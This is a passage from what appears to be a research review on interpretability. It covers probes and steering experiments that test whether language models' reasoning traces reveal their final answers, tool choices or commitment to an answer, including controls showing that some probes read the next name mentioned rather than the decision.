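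The type of choice may matter more. Esakkiraja and colleagues could read GPT-OSS 20B's tool choices before its reasoning, but Cox and colleagues struggled to read most of its answers. The prompt often shows whether a tool fits, while a logical deduction takes several steps. This explains the weak readouts better than it explains why steering failed on answers about anachronisms, which were readable.

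The steering method could explain that failure. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some of its MLP components. Esakkiraja and colleagues excluded it from their steering experiments because they thought this architecture needed a different technique, but Cox and colleagues steered it with their standard method. The next test should apply Cox and colleagues' method to a reasoning model that isn't a mixture-of-experts model. If steering worked there, reasoning training would be a less likely reason for the failure.

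### Is the probe reading the next name?

A probe applied during a chain of thought could also seem to detect a decision when it only detects the next name the model will write. Reasoning that compares Ann, Ben and Cara will usually name each of them. Just before the model writes "Ben", its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name, whether or not Ben is the final answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed a control for this. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. The models wrote out their reasoning with any special thinking mode switched off. The researchers took the activation just before a model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases in which it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe on these activations to predict which candidate the model was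 about to name, and another of the same type to predict its final answer.

| Model | Coming name (chance level) | Final answer (chance level) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The two chance levels differ because the coming name was always a wrong candidate. With five candidates, a guess at the final answer would be right one time in five. A probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer could guess the coming name correctly one time in four, so the researchers used this stricter level for the coming name. After subtracting chance from both scores, the score for the coming name was about 0.70 higher than the score for the final answer in Qwen3.5-4B.

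Several checks support the result. A probe trained on shuffled names scored 0.144, and one tested away from any mention scored 0.204. The advantage of the upcoming name also appeared at earlier layers, starting at layer 20 of 32. To check that their probe could detect a final answer, the researchers added the right candidate's embedding to the activations. This raised the probe's accuracy from 0.221 to 0.975 at full strength, and to 0.317 at one tenth of that strength.

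The model may still contain a weak signal for the final answer. The researchers called a target readable only if its score was at least three standard errors above chance, which is stricter than the usual cut-off of about two. The final-answer probe was 1.7 standard errors above chance with 353 examples. In a larger set of 883, which included cases where the model had already named the right answer, the probe passed the threshold with an accuracy of 0.232. The model might also encode the final answer in a form that this probe can't read.

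### A case where the final answer was easier to read

The order reversed when Han, Kim and Jeon tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its thinking mode switched on. They used an attention probe over all the preceding text and tested it at points where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. The probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, and by 23 points when predicting the next option mentioned.

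On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it was not simply detecting which option was true. Its accuracy was also well above the baseline before the reasoning mentioned any option letter. These results are better evidence of an early preference than a high score on questions the model answers correctly.

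It isn't clear why the order reversed, because the model, thinking mode, task, token positions and type of probe had all changed. A probe that combines many tokens may also detect the final answer more easily, since the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next name mentioned keeps changing. The researchers tried to separate the effects of model and task by testing two models on both tasks, but the probes for the next name did not train reliably on the artificial puzzles, so those comparisons produced no usable result.

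In an exploratory test of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the final answer was again easier to read at one of the two layers. The same model had shown the opposite order on the puzzles, so if this result holds, the choice of model alone can't explain the reversal.

This control matters most for probes used during the reasoning. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. could read choices before the reasoning began, when the model usually wasn't about to name an answer or call a tool.

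### Interventions that failed their checks

Han, Kim and Jeon also tried to test whether the activations they had probed affect the model's final choice. They steered Qwen3.5-4B's activations in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. They first checked whether steering just before the model wrote its answer could change that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

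They then replaced the whole layer-20 activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. The model wrote the other candidate's name in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention.

The change in the next name is unsurprising, but the stable final answers suggest that the model can mention a different candidate without changing its conclusion. The researchers treat this result as exploratory. They ran the test only after the first one had failed, and they had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect.

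Another check failed in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The probe for which option the model would discuss next scored 0.426 even with shuffled labels, although chance should have been about 0.333. Models tend to discuss options in order, so a probe can predict the next one without detecting any preference. The researchers did not count this experiment as support for their main result.

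### Is there a general decision feature?

None of these experiments isolates a general decision feature. The best steering results come from directions for particular choices, such as whether to call a tool. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' control experiment, steering with the direction for choosing between true and false changed no tool calls, which is weak evidence against a direction shared across decisions.

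Other choices also seem to have their own directions. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied how models choose between two documents that support different answers. In a Qwen model, steering along a source-choice direction raised the share of answers based on the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 32.2%. Random directions left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. In a Gemma model, similar steering changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) found that directions for choosing between information in the prompt and knowledge from training transferred poorly between tasks. The researchers point out that a shared non-linear representation could still produce a different linear direction for each task.

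A general feature might instead represent whether the model has settled on an answer, whatever the answer is. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a model had no confident answer, a temporary one or its final one. After training on one set of mathematics problems, the probes were tested on other mathematics, logic and science questions. In 69–99% of responses, they detected the model's commitment to its final answer when it happened or soon after. This is the best evidence here for a signal shared across tasks. But the signal could be confidence or the wording models use after finding an answer, and the researchers did not alter the signal to test whether the model would keep deliberating.

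Language models may represent confidence and commitment separately. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a direction for each, and the two were almost perpendicular. Steering along the confidence direction changed how often a model backtracked after proposing an answer about as much as steering along the commitment direction did. Steering along the commitment direction changed confidence much less than steering along the confidence direction did.

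*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) comes closest to isolating a general feature, though for a narrower behaviour. It examined how a model's own answer influences its next one in 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, this influence depended on a single direction that worked across topics. Removing the direction, while leaving the first token unchanged, barely affected ordinary text prediction in 18 of 19 instruction-tuned models and changed scores on a general knowledge test by at most 3.5 points. But in two Qwen3 models, removing it also changed answers to standalone questions. The direction carries the effect of an answer the model has already written, so it doesn't explain how the model chose that answer.
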